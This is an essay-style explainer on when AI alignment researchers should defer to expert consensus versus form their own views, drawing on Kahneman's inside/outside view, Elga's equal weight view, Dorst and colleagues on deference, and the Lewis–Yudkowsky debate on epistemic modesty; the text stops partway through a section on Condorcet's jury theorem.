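# When alignment researchers should defer to consensus and when they should build their own view

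## What do "deferring" and "having an inside view" mean?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. The field is small and young, and its approaches vary widely. Some researchers study idealised agents mathematically, some train models on human feedback, and others practise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained neural network is computing. They disagree about which of these approaches will still help with much stronger systems, and nobody can responsibly run the most direct test, which is to build such a system and see whether it goes wrong. So alignment researchers, like other scientists, take a good deal on trust from one another, and they argue about how much they should.

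A graduate with good mathematics and some programming might have a year to find a research direction. Most of the people she meets favour interpretability, but two or three others, who impress her just as much, think it is a dead end. She can't fully follow either argument, and probably won't be able to until she has spent a few years doing the work she is trying to choose. Neel Nanda, now an interpretability researcher, was once in roughly this position. He recounts in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) that people told him to think for himself. He took this to mean that he had to settle which directions were useful before he graduated, and he found this so stressful that he almost left the field. He did three internships in a year, one theoretical and two empirical, and then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability without being sure that it was his best option.

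To defer is to adopt another person's belief, decision or choice of direction because it is theirs, without having checked the reasons. A newcomer who accepts a claim because a colleague believes it is deferring, whereas being convinced by the colleague's argument is ordinary learning. Deference comes in degrees, since the newcomer might give the colleague's opinion only enough weight to settle a close call.

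What she defers about also matters. She may take a fact on trust, such as that a published result holds up on larger models. She may accept a decision, such as her supervisor's choice of which experiment to run this month. She may take up a research direction because the people around her have, even if she doesn't expect it to succeed. For example, she can work on interpretability for three years while thinking that it will probably fail. And she may absorb a sense of which questions matter. One failed experiment can correct a false belief about a result, but a poor choice of direction wastes years, and a mistaken sense of which questions matter may never be tested.

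Deference about what matters is also the easiest kind to miss. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers evidence that the field's members draw its boundaries more narrowly in practice than they would if asked. Many would probably agree that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, yet they often treat some of these projects as marginal or as not safety research at all. Newcomers pick up this narrower boundary as they learn the field, without anyone having to ask them to.

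Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about deference for the effective altruism community, from which many alignment researchers come, distinguishes two reasons for deferring. Epistemic deferring means giving another person's view extra weight because that person is better placed to know. Deferring to authority means going along with a decision because of a social arrangement, such as when it comes from a boss, a client, or the law. For example, a research assistant defers to her supervisor's authority but keeps her own opinion if she runs the experiment he picked while telling him that she expects the other one to be more informative.

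People easily confuse the two, because supervisors often do know more. A team may adopt a working assumption to get on with the job, and a year later its members believe it. Cotton-Barratt recommends that leaders ask for obedience openly. He argues that leaders who are too shy to say "please follow the plan even if you doubt it" will pressure people to share the beliefs behind the plan, which coordinates them less well and does more harm to their judgement. He argues from experience, without data, but his account does explain how a group can come to look more unanimous than it is.

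### Two meanings of "inside view"

The advice that unsettled Nanda was to form an "inside view". The phrase comes from the psychology of forecasting, where it had nothing to do with trusting oneself over other people. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed to produce a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how other teams had fared from a similar stage. The expert answered that about 40% had given up and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He added that this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team finished about eight years later.

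*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the first way of estimating the "inside view", in which the forecaster reasons from the plan and the particulars of the case. The "outside view" ignores those particulars and uses a base rate, which is how a reference class of similar cases turned out. Many later readers learned the story from *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that reprinted the passage. In a later account in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman attributed the close match to luck and defended the outside view on the general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

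Nobody needed to defer to anyone to fill in those slips of paper, and the estimates were all wrong in the same direction. The outside view came later and rested on one man's memory, which his colleagues accepted without checking. So the kind of evidence a person uses is separate from whose judgement she relies on. She can compute a base rate herself, or borrow someone else's detailed model without verifying it.

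Later usage blurred this distinction. Kahneman's terms spread on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish much of their informal thinking. The early debate there was still about forecasting. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* records that the economist Robin Hanson wanted predictions about the far future to start from reference classes, and that Yudkowsky objected that this was "reference class tennis", in which one person classes the internet with the invention of agriculture, another classes it with television, and neither has a way to persuade the other. As late as 2013, the LessWrong post *Model Combination and Adjustment* defined both terms much as Kahneman had.

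By 2017, the philosophical essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, by Gregory Lewis, was using "inside view" for a person's own reading of the evidence before she allows for what others think. Nanda, writing in 2022, uses it for a clear model and argument in one's own head that runs from basic beliefs to a conclusion without relying on other people. For him, the outside view is believing something because smart people believe it. He notes that forecasters use the terms differently, and the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* now lists both senses. The change of meaning also reversed the advice. Forecasters generally consider the outside view the better guide, but the prevailing mood in the community Nanda was joining was that inside views were good and outside views bad.

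In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021), who forecasts AI progress, tried to stop the loose use of "outside view" and "inside view". He listed what people had meant by each term, from his memory of hundreds of conversations. The "outside view" list includes reference classes, but also extrapolated trends, corrections for suspected bias, the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction, and deference to the many. The "inside view" list includes detailed causal models, vivid imagining, subject expertise, and deference to the few. Deference appears on both lists, as does Ajeya Cotra's model for estimating when transformative AI will arrive.

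He complained that reference-class forecasting had earned some respect, and that people were claiming the same respect for hunches by calling them "outside views". He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He wanted people to stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead, as in "I'm deferring to the markets on this one."

Two reviewers on LessWrong disagreed. One thought many of the listed uses were legitimate and had seen the slogan make conversations worse. The other kept using the words because he saw a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo conceded that the milder version of his advice was sensible but stood by the stronger one. A ban may well go too far, but his complaint is hard to answer when the issue is deference. A newcomer who says that interpretability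 looks promising "on the outside view" may have counted how often comparable research programmes succeeded, or she may have counted how many people around her think it is promising.

### Independent impressions

A more exact pair of terms covers part of the same distinction. A person's independent impression is what she would believe before adjusting for what others think, and her all-things-considered belief is what she believes after weighing their opinions. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to 2008, when Rolf Nelson, a commenter on Hanson's blog, complained that there was no accepted name for the opinion each person holds before factoring in everyone else's. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", and the term caught on after some years of disuse.

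Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that some interpretability method will still work on far more capable systems. A colleague, whose judgement she trusts as much as her own, has separately arrived at 80%. She gives the two opinions equal weight, so her all-things-considered belief becomes 50%, while her independent impression stays at 20%.

The distinction matters when people report their numbers. Suppose each person averages their own impression with whatever the other reports. The newcomer speaks first and says 20%. He averages that with his own 80% and reports 50%. She then averages 20% and 50% and gets 35%. They have used the same two impressions and the same rule but still disagree, because the figure he reported already included her opinion. If he had said 80%, both would have ended at 50%. Lewis, whose essay gives an example with a personal credence of 0.8 and an adjusted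 one of 0.6, concludes that the personal figure is usually more helpful to make public, because others can then combine the figures themselves. People who accept the distinction disagree about whether the newcomer should choose her research by the 20% or by the 50%.

The line between the two is less sharp than the arithmetic suggests. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a strict version in which a person's impressions rest only on evidence they have verified themselves. Hanson liked the proposal but asked how it would treat a fact that someone looked up in an encyclopedia last week, or vaguely remembers looking up years ago. Under the strict version, almost nobody has impressions about anything large. The looser version is more usable. It lets the newcomer count a colleague's reasons, so far as she knows them, but not the fact that the colleague finds them convincing. Even then,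 an independent impression can be a bare hunch, like the one she has on her first day. She doesn't yet have an inside view in the later sense, which requires a model of the reasons.

### A field before its first paradigm

In most sciences, a beginner without a model of her own can find out who has a good one. Alignment researchers often say this is harder in their field because it is "pre-paradigmatic", a term that *A Newcomer's Guide to the Technical AI Safety Field* introduces to beginners. The term comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In "The Route to Normal Science", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he describes a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them problems to work on.

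Kuhn writes that students of light shared no such achievement before Newton. One school thought light consisted of particles coming off bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and each stressed the phenomena its own theory explained best. There were no standard methods, so every author rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. The study of electricity in the early eighteenth century was similar, with almost as many theories as important experimenters. Then Benjamin Franklin gave a convincing explanation of the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, and most of the field adopted his theory.

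Electricians still disagreed after Franklin, dividing from 1759 over whether electricity was one fluid or two. But they soon agreed that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps carried on with the same work. Before its first paradigm, a field lacks agreement on what would count as an answer more than it lacks agreement on the answers themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* makes the same point about paradigms in the narrow sense of model solutions, which, among other things, supply the standard for judging new solutions.

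Without that standard, the usual signs of expertise lose much of their value. A degree certifies that its holder has learned the field's model solutions, peer reviewers apply the shared standard, and a track record lists problems that everyone agrees a person solved. In a field with no shared standard, these signs mostly show that a person ranks high in one school of thought. In the mid-eighteenth century, for example, the Abbé Nollet was the most influential researcher on electricity in continental Europe, and a sensible newcomer in Paris would have deferred to him. By Franklin's account, Nollet lived to be almost the last member of his own school.

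Independent checking could make up for some of this, but alignment may have little of it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, Navaie did all the coding alone, and a new paper can't cite a replication that comes after it, so the claims may have been checked later. Still, a beginner relying on those ten papers would have had only their authors' word for each central claim.

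Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, accepts Kuhn's label for alignment but notes that people broadly agree on the cluster of problems that needs a paradigm. Some writers on alignment object to borrowing from Kuhn at all, because his evidence is a set of case histories and much of it concerns sciences that aim at discovery, whereas alignment has something to build. Kuhn made a related exception himself. He observed that specialist journals and societies have usually arrived together with a first paradigm in the sciences, but not in medicine, technology or law, which exist to meet an outside need. Alignment's conferences and training programmes are therefore poor evidence that it has acquired a paradigm.

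The most direct challenge concerns interpretability, the newcomer's likely choice. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks. That paradigm includes the idea that networks represent things, often across many neurons, and the practices of finding which inputs excite a neuron most and disabling a part to see what changes. He grants that the question is partly subjective, that someone who regards interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic, and that the inherited paradigm has not taken neuroscientists very far. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, a post from the opposite side, illustrates that last weakness with a thought experiment from neuroscience, in which the same disabling technique is applied to a microprocessor and fails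 to reveal how the chip works, even though engineers understand it completely.

In the comments under Sharkey's post, the researcher Adam Shai suspected that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm yet, and asked what difference the word should make to anyone's work. Sharkey was not sure that it made much, but it makes some difference to a newcomer deciding whom to trust. If Sharkey is right, she can find out who is skilled at interpretability by the standards of its own tradition, but she would still have to judge whether that skill makes a person right about which methods will keep a far more capable system safe.

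## How far should one person defer if accuracy is all that matters?

Suppose the newcomer has somehow settled whom to trust, and that all she wants from her beliefs is accuracy. She doesn't mind whether they are original or whether they help her colleagues. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what she should then do with another person's opinion, and much of that work starts from one rule:

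$$P(A \mid \text{the expert's credence in } A \text{ is } x) = x$$

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the vertical bar means "given that". Anyone who follows the rule adopts the expert's credence, whatever it is. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives the example of his local weather forecaster. When she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does he.

### Information and judgement

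Elga notices that he trusts the forecaster in two respects. He assumes that she has all his information about the weather and more, and that she draws the right conclusions from it.

A forecaster who is drunk may have every satellite picture and still misread them. She has better information than Elga but worse judgement, and he would be wrong to copy her number. A sober forecaster may have excellent judgement and lack one important fact. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't copy that number either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding:

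$$P(A \mid \text{the advisor's credences are } P') = P'(A \mid X)$$

Here X is whatever he knows and the forecaster doesn't. If she would raise her estimate to 40% on hearing about the seeding, he should believe 40%. Elga calls an advisor treated this way a "guru", and keeps "expert" for someone whose information one trusts as well. The newcomer may need gurus more often than experts. A senior researcher may reason about interpretability far better than she does without having seen the experiment of hers that failed last week. She should work out what he would think if he had seen it, and she can usually ask him.

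Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she had gone mad. Even a perfect advisor wouldn't deserve absolute trust, because Elga can't be certain he is good at recognising perfect advisors.

### Experts who doubt themselves

The rule also fails when the expert is unsure of her own reliability, and the best judge in a field may well not know that she is the best. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert "modest", meaning that she isn't certain her own opinions are the ones to follow.

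One of their examples can be retold with the newcomer in it. Two colleagues, Priya and Tom, have studied a method for monitoring AI systems. Priya gives it a 90% chance of working on much larger models, and Tom gives it 20%. One of them is the better judge of such methods, but nobody is sure which. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone knows that Priya is the better judge if the method works and Tom is if it doesn't. The newcomer gives it 50%. She wants to follow the "expert", meaning whichever of the two is the better judge.

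Under the rule, if the expert's credence is 90%, the newcomer's should be 90% too. But if the newcomer learned that the expert's credence was 90%, she would know that the expert was Priya and that the method works, so her credence should be 100%. The rule therefore implies two different credences at once. This happens because Priya is only 90% sure that she is the better judge, while the newcomer takes it as given that Priya is.

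An earlier repair treats this as a case of missing information, much as Elga does with the cloud-seeding. The newcomer should adopt whatever the expert would believe on learning that she is the expert. Priya would go to 100%, so the contradiction disappears. Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired rule is far too permissive. Suppose instead that Priya gives the method 20% and Tom gives it 80%, with everything else the same. If the method works, the expert is Priya, who doubts it, and if it fails, the expert is Tom, who expects it to work. Yet either of them would still become certain of the right answer on learning who the expert was, so the newcomer can satisfy the repaired rule while knowing that the expert favors the wrong answer.

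Dorst and colleagues propose that one person defers to another if, whatever the decision, she would rather use the other's opinions than her own. Their slogan is "deferring opinions is deferring decisions", and they compare deference to giving someone power of attorney.

With the original figures, suppose someone offers the newcomer a bet that pays 1 if the method works and costs her 5 if it fails. At 50% she expects to lose 2, so she would refuse and get nothing. Suppose the better judge decides for her instead. If the method works, that judge is Priya, who at 90% expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Priya accepts, and the newcomer wins 1. If the method fails, the judge is Tom, who at 20% expects a loss of 3.8 and refuses. Handing over the decision is therefore worth 0.5 to her on average, compared with 0 for deciding herself. If the possible loss were 20, Priya would refuse too, and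 handing over the decision would leave the newcomer no worse off. She can't lose on average by handing over any decision that depends on whether the method works, because the better judge will always be closer to the truth than she is. With the swapped figures and an even bet that could be taken on either side, the better judge would pick the losing side every time.

The newcomer can pass this test without matching anyone's number. Dorst and colleagues prove that the test is equivalent to a looser rule. For any quantity, if she learns that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, her own should be at least *t* too. They also prove that the test is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. So someone who cares only about accuracy should defer to the same experts as someone who cares only about good decisions. Following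 the expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough to pass the test. They found a case with three possibilities in which someone who does that would still lose 0.26 on average by letting the expert take a particular bet, when refusing it would lose nothing.

Trusting one expert with any decision is a demanding standard, and Dorst and colleagues suggest limiting the test to a particular question. People defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post on the same idea, describes an advisor, Alice, who is overconfident whenever she is 75% sure. Letting her decide can still be worthwhile. Similarly, the newcomer might let her supervisor choose the next experiment, while privately discounting his confidence, but choose her research direction herself.

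### Does the expert's view replace one's own reasons?

After the newcomer learns the expert's opinion, she still has her own reading of the evidence, and philosophers disagree about what she should do with it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described "preemptive" reasons, which replace a person's other reasons rather than adding to them. An arbitrator's ruling, for example, replaces the two sides' arguments. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief, and Thomas Grundmann defends a similar view. On their view, as Worsnip describes it in *Deference to Experts*, a person without expertise should put her own assessment aside entirely and believe what the experts say.

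The usual argument for always deferring to an expert is that it gets more answers right. Suppose the expert answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a newcomer 60%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions they will disagree on 42, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. When the newcomer chooses her own answer over the expert's, she is six times as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse. She would score 90% by always deferring, but 84% if she chose her own answer in one disagreement out of five.

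Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she defends what is often called a total evidence view, which treats the expert as an advisor whose testimony a person adds to the evidence they already have. In the example, the newcomer still shouldn't overrule the expert, but her confidence should depend on whether they agree. She should be about 93% confident in their answer when they agree, and about 86% confident in his when they disagree. Preemption leaves her at 90% either way, so it ignores the little information that her own judgment adds.

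Defenders of preemption can accept this arithmetic. Worsnip suggests on their behalf that perhaps an ideal thinker would give her own opinion a little weight, but real people are overconfident and would give it too much. Setting it aside altogether may be the best policy they can follow. Whether it is depends on how people behave when they try to weigh their own view against an expert's. In *Authority or Autonomy?*, Worsnip, Lane and Napolitano (2025) found little work connecting the philosophers' question of when people ought to defer with the psychologists' question of when they do.

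The two views differ more sharply when an expert says something absurd. Suppose the newcomer's supervisor, who is usually right, tells her that a network of four neurons has memorised the whole of Wikipedia. Before he told her, she put the chance of this at one in a million. Suppose also that he would certainly tell her this if it were true, and that there is one chance in a thousand he would tell her if it were false, because he is joking or has misread a plot. On the total evidence view, his word raises her credence about a thousandfold, to roughly one in a thousand, so she still doesn't believe him. On the preemption view, she should believe him, because his testimony replaces everything she knows about how little four neurons can store.

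A defender of preemption can reply that a man who says this is clearly not acting as an authority at that moment, just as Elga's forecaster isn't when drunk. But the newcomer can tell that something is wrong only by using the knowledge of networks that preemption required her to set aside. So Lackey's objection succeeds against preemption as a universal rule, but it barely weakens the case for preemption as a habit for ordinary claims in fields one knows little about.

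Worsnip thinks the objection has much less force against a broad consensus. It is hard to imagine nearly all the real experts on a subject agreeing on something ridiculous, and if they did, the strange-sounding claim might be a discovery, since scientific truths are often counter-intuitive. He also thinks preemption is most plausible for people too untrained to assess the evidence at all. Someone without training who opens a file of raw climate data to see whether humans are warming the planet, for example, would only add noise by relying on his own reading.

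A sense of absurdity is therefore only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. The newcomer knows a lot about what four neurons can do but hardly anything about AI systems that nobody has built yet. If a claim about those systems strikes her as science fiction, she has learned little about whether it is true.

Preemption also requires experts who have reached an answer. When experts disagree widely, the philosopher Michael Huemer recommends that lay people suspend judgement, because they probably can't answer a question that the experts couldn't. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* considers what expertise remains in such a field. One suggestion is that widespread disagreement threatens knowledge of the primary questions, which the field exists to answer, but not knowledge of the secondary ones, which concern the relevant evidence and arguments. Many alignment researchers seem to be experts only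 on the secondary questions. They can explain the arguments about whether interpretability will scale without knowing whether it will. Such an advisor is worth listening to at length, but has no settled answer for a newcomer to adopt.

### Disagreement between equals

In a few years she will mostly be disagreeing with people who are no better placed to judge than she is. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. Elga counts someone as your peer if, before looking into the matter, you expected the two of you to be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. He defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. His main argument is as follows.

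1. A racegoer thinks that his friend judges close finishes exactly as well as he does.
2. They watch a race. He is confident that Horse A won, and she is just as confident that Horse B did. Suppose it is reasonable for him to be 70% sure that he is the one who is right.
3. He then has some evidence that he is the better judge. After a long series of such disagreements, with 70% confidence each time, he could become almost certain of it.
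4. But nobody has told him who won any of the races. All he has done is compare his answers with hers, and that can't show whose answers are better.
5. So it was never reasonable for him to be 70% sure. The same argument rules out every figure above 50%, and every figure below it.

People usually resist the fourth premise. According to the "right reasons" view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* attributes to Thomas Kelly, what each person should believe depends on what the evidence in fact supports. If the racegoer saw the finish correctly, he may keep his belief, and his friend should revise hers. This may correctly describe which belief is better supported, but it is poor advice for someone who wants to be accurate, because both friends think they saw the finish correctly. Elga adds that even a racegoer who had judged most of the races better could not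 find this out by comparing his judgments with his friend's.

Giving equal weight still allows a person to consider the details of a disagreement. In a case Elga discusses, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The one who got $28 can still be confident that he is right, because before doing the sum he would have said that if his friend reached an answer he found insane, she had probably made the mistake. But if she finds his answer just as insane, and each of them has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind, his confidence that he is right should return to 50%.

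It doesn't always mean averaging, either. The newcomer who moved from 20% to 50% on hearing her colleague's 80% was using a shortcut, and a footnote in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* gives a case, from the software developer Hal Finney, where that shortcut fails. Two coins have landed heads, and each of two people has seen a different one. Each reports a 50% chance that both coins are heads. The average is 50%, but both people should now be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. In *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) looked for an exact probabilistic version of the view and found that several of the obvious candidates don't work. These problems don't refute the idea that a peer's judgement counts as much as one's own, but nobody should expect a single formula to express it.

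A more practical worry is that the equal weight view would leave people with no convictions. On any hard political or scientific question, a thoughtful person knows equally thoughtful people who disagree with her. Elga answers with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, the role of rights in ethics, and much else. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these related questions, so even before they discuss abortion, she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it. Beth is clever and well informed, but Ann doesn't count her as a peer on this subject, so the view doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

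This lets people keep their convictions, but Elga accepts that in practice they will defer most to advisors who already agree with them about related matters. In alignment, an interpretability researcher and a theorist who studies idealised agents may disagree about what future systems will be like, which experiments are informative and what would count as success. By Elga's reasoning, each may discount the other's view, much as Kuhn's rival schools did before Newton. Elga adds that people who share much of their outlook, and disagree only about a few linked issues, may still have to treat each other as peers. He thinks such cases make up only a small part of the disagreement about hotly disputed matters, but that his view still requires people to defer a good deal more than they do now.

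### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

*In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* leaves less room for this escape, because Lewis asks what an outsider would believe. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons. Adam is 80% confident that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows only these two figures and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable, so he has no reason to favour either and should say 60%. If they argue about ten thousand trees, Oliver will make smaller errors by splitting the difference each time than by consistently siding with one of them.

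Lewis then argues that Adam should do what Oliver does. Adam finds the shape of the leaves convincing and can't see why Beatrice doesn't, but she can't see why he does, and they are equally likely to be the one missing something. Adam also shouldn't start from Oliver's 60% and adjust it upwards because of the leaves. They are already the reason Adam said 80%, so he would be counting them twice.

If many people make independent errors, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of a hundred guesses is typically about ten times closer to the truth than a single guess. Real experts share sources and training, which weakens the effect. Where others know far more, Lewis compares one's own opinion to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock, and someone who can read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial.

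He concludes that a person's own conviction should almost always count for no more than one other peer's. His rule of thumb is to find the class of experts for a question and believe what they agree on. If they don't agree, one should have little confidence in any answer. Someone who wants to reject the experts as biased must explain "How are you better?" An amateur who thinks that ideology distorts economics has to explain why it doesn't distort amateurs' views too, and the economists will still know more economics. Someone who thinks she has found an argument the experts missed should estimate how much it would change the experts' minds, and then show it to them.

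Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a book-length attack on this general kind of reasoning. It argues against the idea that you can't expect to do better than respected people because, if you believe you can, you may be deluding yourself. The book appeared at about the same time as Lewis's essay. When Lewis posted the essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky had only Lewis's strong version in mind.

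He suggests instead looking at how a group forms its opinions and what happens when it makes a mistake. He wouldn't try to outguess the stock market about next month's share prices, because thousands of well-paid people with excellent data are already trying, they find out quickly whether they were right, and anyone who spots an error can earn a fortune by correcting it. By the same reasoning, a $20 bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for several hours is probably fake.

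Yudkowsky had, however, come to believe from reading economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know better than its governors. He answered that the governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and that nobody outside the bank could profit by correcting its policy, so a large mistake could last for years. Soon afterwards a new governor set out to double the money supply, and Yudkowsky reports that Japan's real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%.

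This is thin evidence for trusting oneself. Growth figures have many causes, and Yudkowsky chose the example himself, calling it "cherry-picked". He also acknowledges that he had been badly wrong about the causes of obesity and had lost money to the same friend by betting that AI would improve more slowly than it did. Nobel laureates had criticised the bank's policy too, so a modest person who consulted economists more widely might have reached the same conclusion. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and replies that governments adopt only the most respectable of his unusual opinions, so only those can be tested against events.

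People can also use his method to justify almost anything. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that careless people will detect a broken system whenever they look for one, and will end up dismissing what physicists say about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken.

Lewis grants that whole professions can go wrong and that people can sometimes see why, but he denies that seeing why usually helps them. For example, drug company research is biased, but good results are still easier to get with a drug that works, so the research is better than nothing and may be better than a layman's reading. He has also looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and he judges that their bold claims come true more often than chance would suggest but less than half the time. When such a person attacks a consensus, Lewis would become less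 confident in it without switching sides.

Lewis and Yudkowsky are closer in principle than they sound. Lewis allows for adjusting the weight given to biased experts, and Yudkowsky defers completely where he thinks the incentives are good. They disagree mainly about how well an outsider can tell when a group of experts has gone wrong. That is a question about track records, and neither has a systematic set of cases.

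By Yudkowsky's criteria, a consensus among alignment researchers deserves less trust than a share price. Mistakes about systems far more capable than today's may go undiscovered for years, and nobody gets rich by correcting them. He says academics did almost no work on alignment before 2015, and asks whether he should have concluded that there was no useful work to do. But the newcomer's own guess isn't necessarily any better, because she works with the same poor feedback and Lewis's question still applies to her.

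Lewis once faced something like her situation. When he wrote the essay, he studied global catastrophic biological risks, a field he describes as close to pre-paradigmatic. He had also estimated how much death and disability a doctor prevents over a career, a question almost nobody else had looked into. With no close peers to consult on that, he checked his estimate against more distant experts and tried to imagine whether a larger number of reasonable people would agree with him. If a field is so divided that even its most capable members show no tendency towards the truth, he offers only "a counsel of despair", which is to expect to do no better than they did.

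### Modesty about modesty

Strong modesty implies that a person should also defer to others about how modest to be. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and philosophers disagree about it. Lewis admits that views like his are in the minority among epistemologists and among his cleverer friends. A strongly modest person should therefore defer to the majority and become less modest.

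Lewis has several partial answers. Some of his opponents may mean only that a person is allowed to keep her view, not that keeping it will make her more accurate. Milder views have a similar problem, since anyone who gives disagreement some weight must also give some weight to people who say it deserves none. The views that avoid the problem entirely, such as ignoring all disagreement, are the least plausible. Lewis finally exempts modesty from its own rule, which he concedes is inelegant.

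The exemption does look arbitrary, which is a reason to doubt that modesty is correct. But it is no reason to think that modest people will be less accurate about oaks or share prices, since someone who followed the rule while doubting it would get the same results as someone who believed it.

### Choosing whom to follow

The other objection is more serious because it applies every time someone uses the rule. Before deferring to the experts on a question, a person has to decide who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether there will soon be bombs vastly more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, she has to know that the question is really about physics, and working that out takes a good part of the thinking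 that deference was supposed to spare her.

Selection effects make it harder to choose whom to defer to. Lewis notes that most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists. Philosophers of religion have thought most about whether God exists, but many of them may have entered the field because they already believed. The newcomer faces the same problem if she asks interpretability researchers whether interpretability will keep a far more capable system safe. They know the methods best, but few people join the field if they think its methods are hopeless. Machine learning engineers in general have no stake in interpretability, but most of them have spent little time on the question.

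Lewis accepts that sorting this out starts to look like forming an inside view, and that so many adjustable judgements make strong modesty work less well. Carl Shulman, who thought modesty would lead either to absurd conclusions or to cheating, prompted him to publish some of his own figures. Lewis gave theism a 10% probability. Most of the world believes, but he discounted that heavily because people don't arrive at the belief independently, and he discounted the views of philosophers of religion because of selection effects. Those discounts may well be right, but a theist would have chosen different ones and could also have called the result modest.

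His best fix is to split a question into parts and defer on each. He mentions astronomers who dismissed space travel, though they agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would need. They didn't know whether anyone could build something to supply it. A person can use her own judgement to separate these two questions, then ask the right people about each. The newcomer could ask interpretability researchers whether a tool works on today's models, and ask someone else how much future models will resemble them. This is an improvement, but it still depends on her seeing where the question divides, and there may be nobody to ask about how future models will compare.

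None of these accounts explains how to find the right people. Elga explains what to do with an advisor's opinion after deciding how far to trust her judgement, but not how to make that decision. Dorst and colleagues show what an expert's opinions must be like to deserve deference, which helps only someone who can already tell whose opinions are like that. Worsnip explains why the right people are hard to identify. Titles and reputation are easy to see but don't guarantee reliability, and checking a track record requires an independent way of knowing the answers.

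The accounts also concern one person at a time. If twenty alignment researchers each lean slightly towards one of five approaches, each might become more accurate by moving towards the view of the best informed. But if they also chose their work by that belief, all twenty could end up on one approach, with nobody left to find out whether it was wrong. Lewis says that if everyone deferred in this way, nobody would discover anything. He suggests keeping two sets of beliefs, and quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to work out his own view of the economy ignoring the consensus but thinks that anyone made dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Sumner was also one of the bloggers who had persuaded Yudkowsky that the Bank of Japan was wrong.

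## How much is the agreement of many researchers worth?

If everyone in a field believed whatever its experts agreed on, as Lewis recommends, that agreement would soon come largely from people deferring to one another. So when the newcomer hears that 80 of 100 alignment researchers favour some approach, she also needs to know how they came to favour it.

The classic argument for trusting the judgment of many people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member is more likely than not to be right, and the votes are independent, then the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. Competence matters as much as numbers, because if each voter is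 right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

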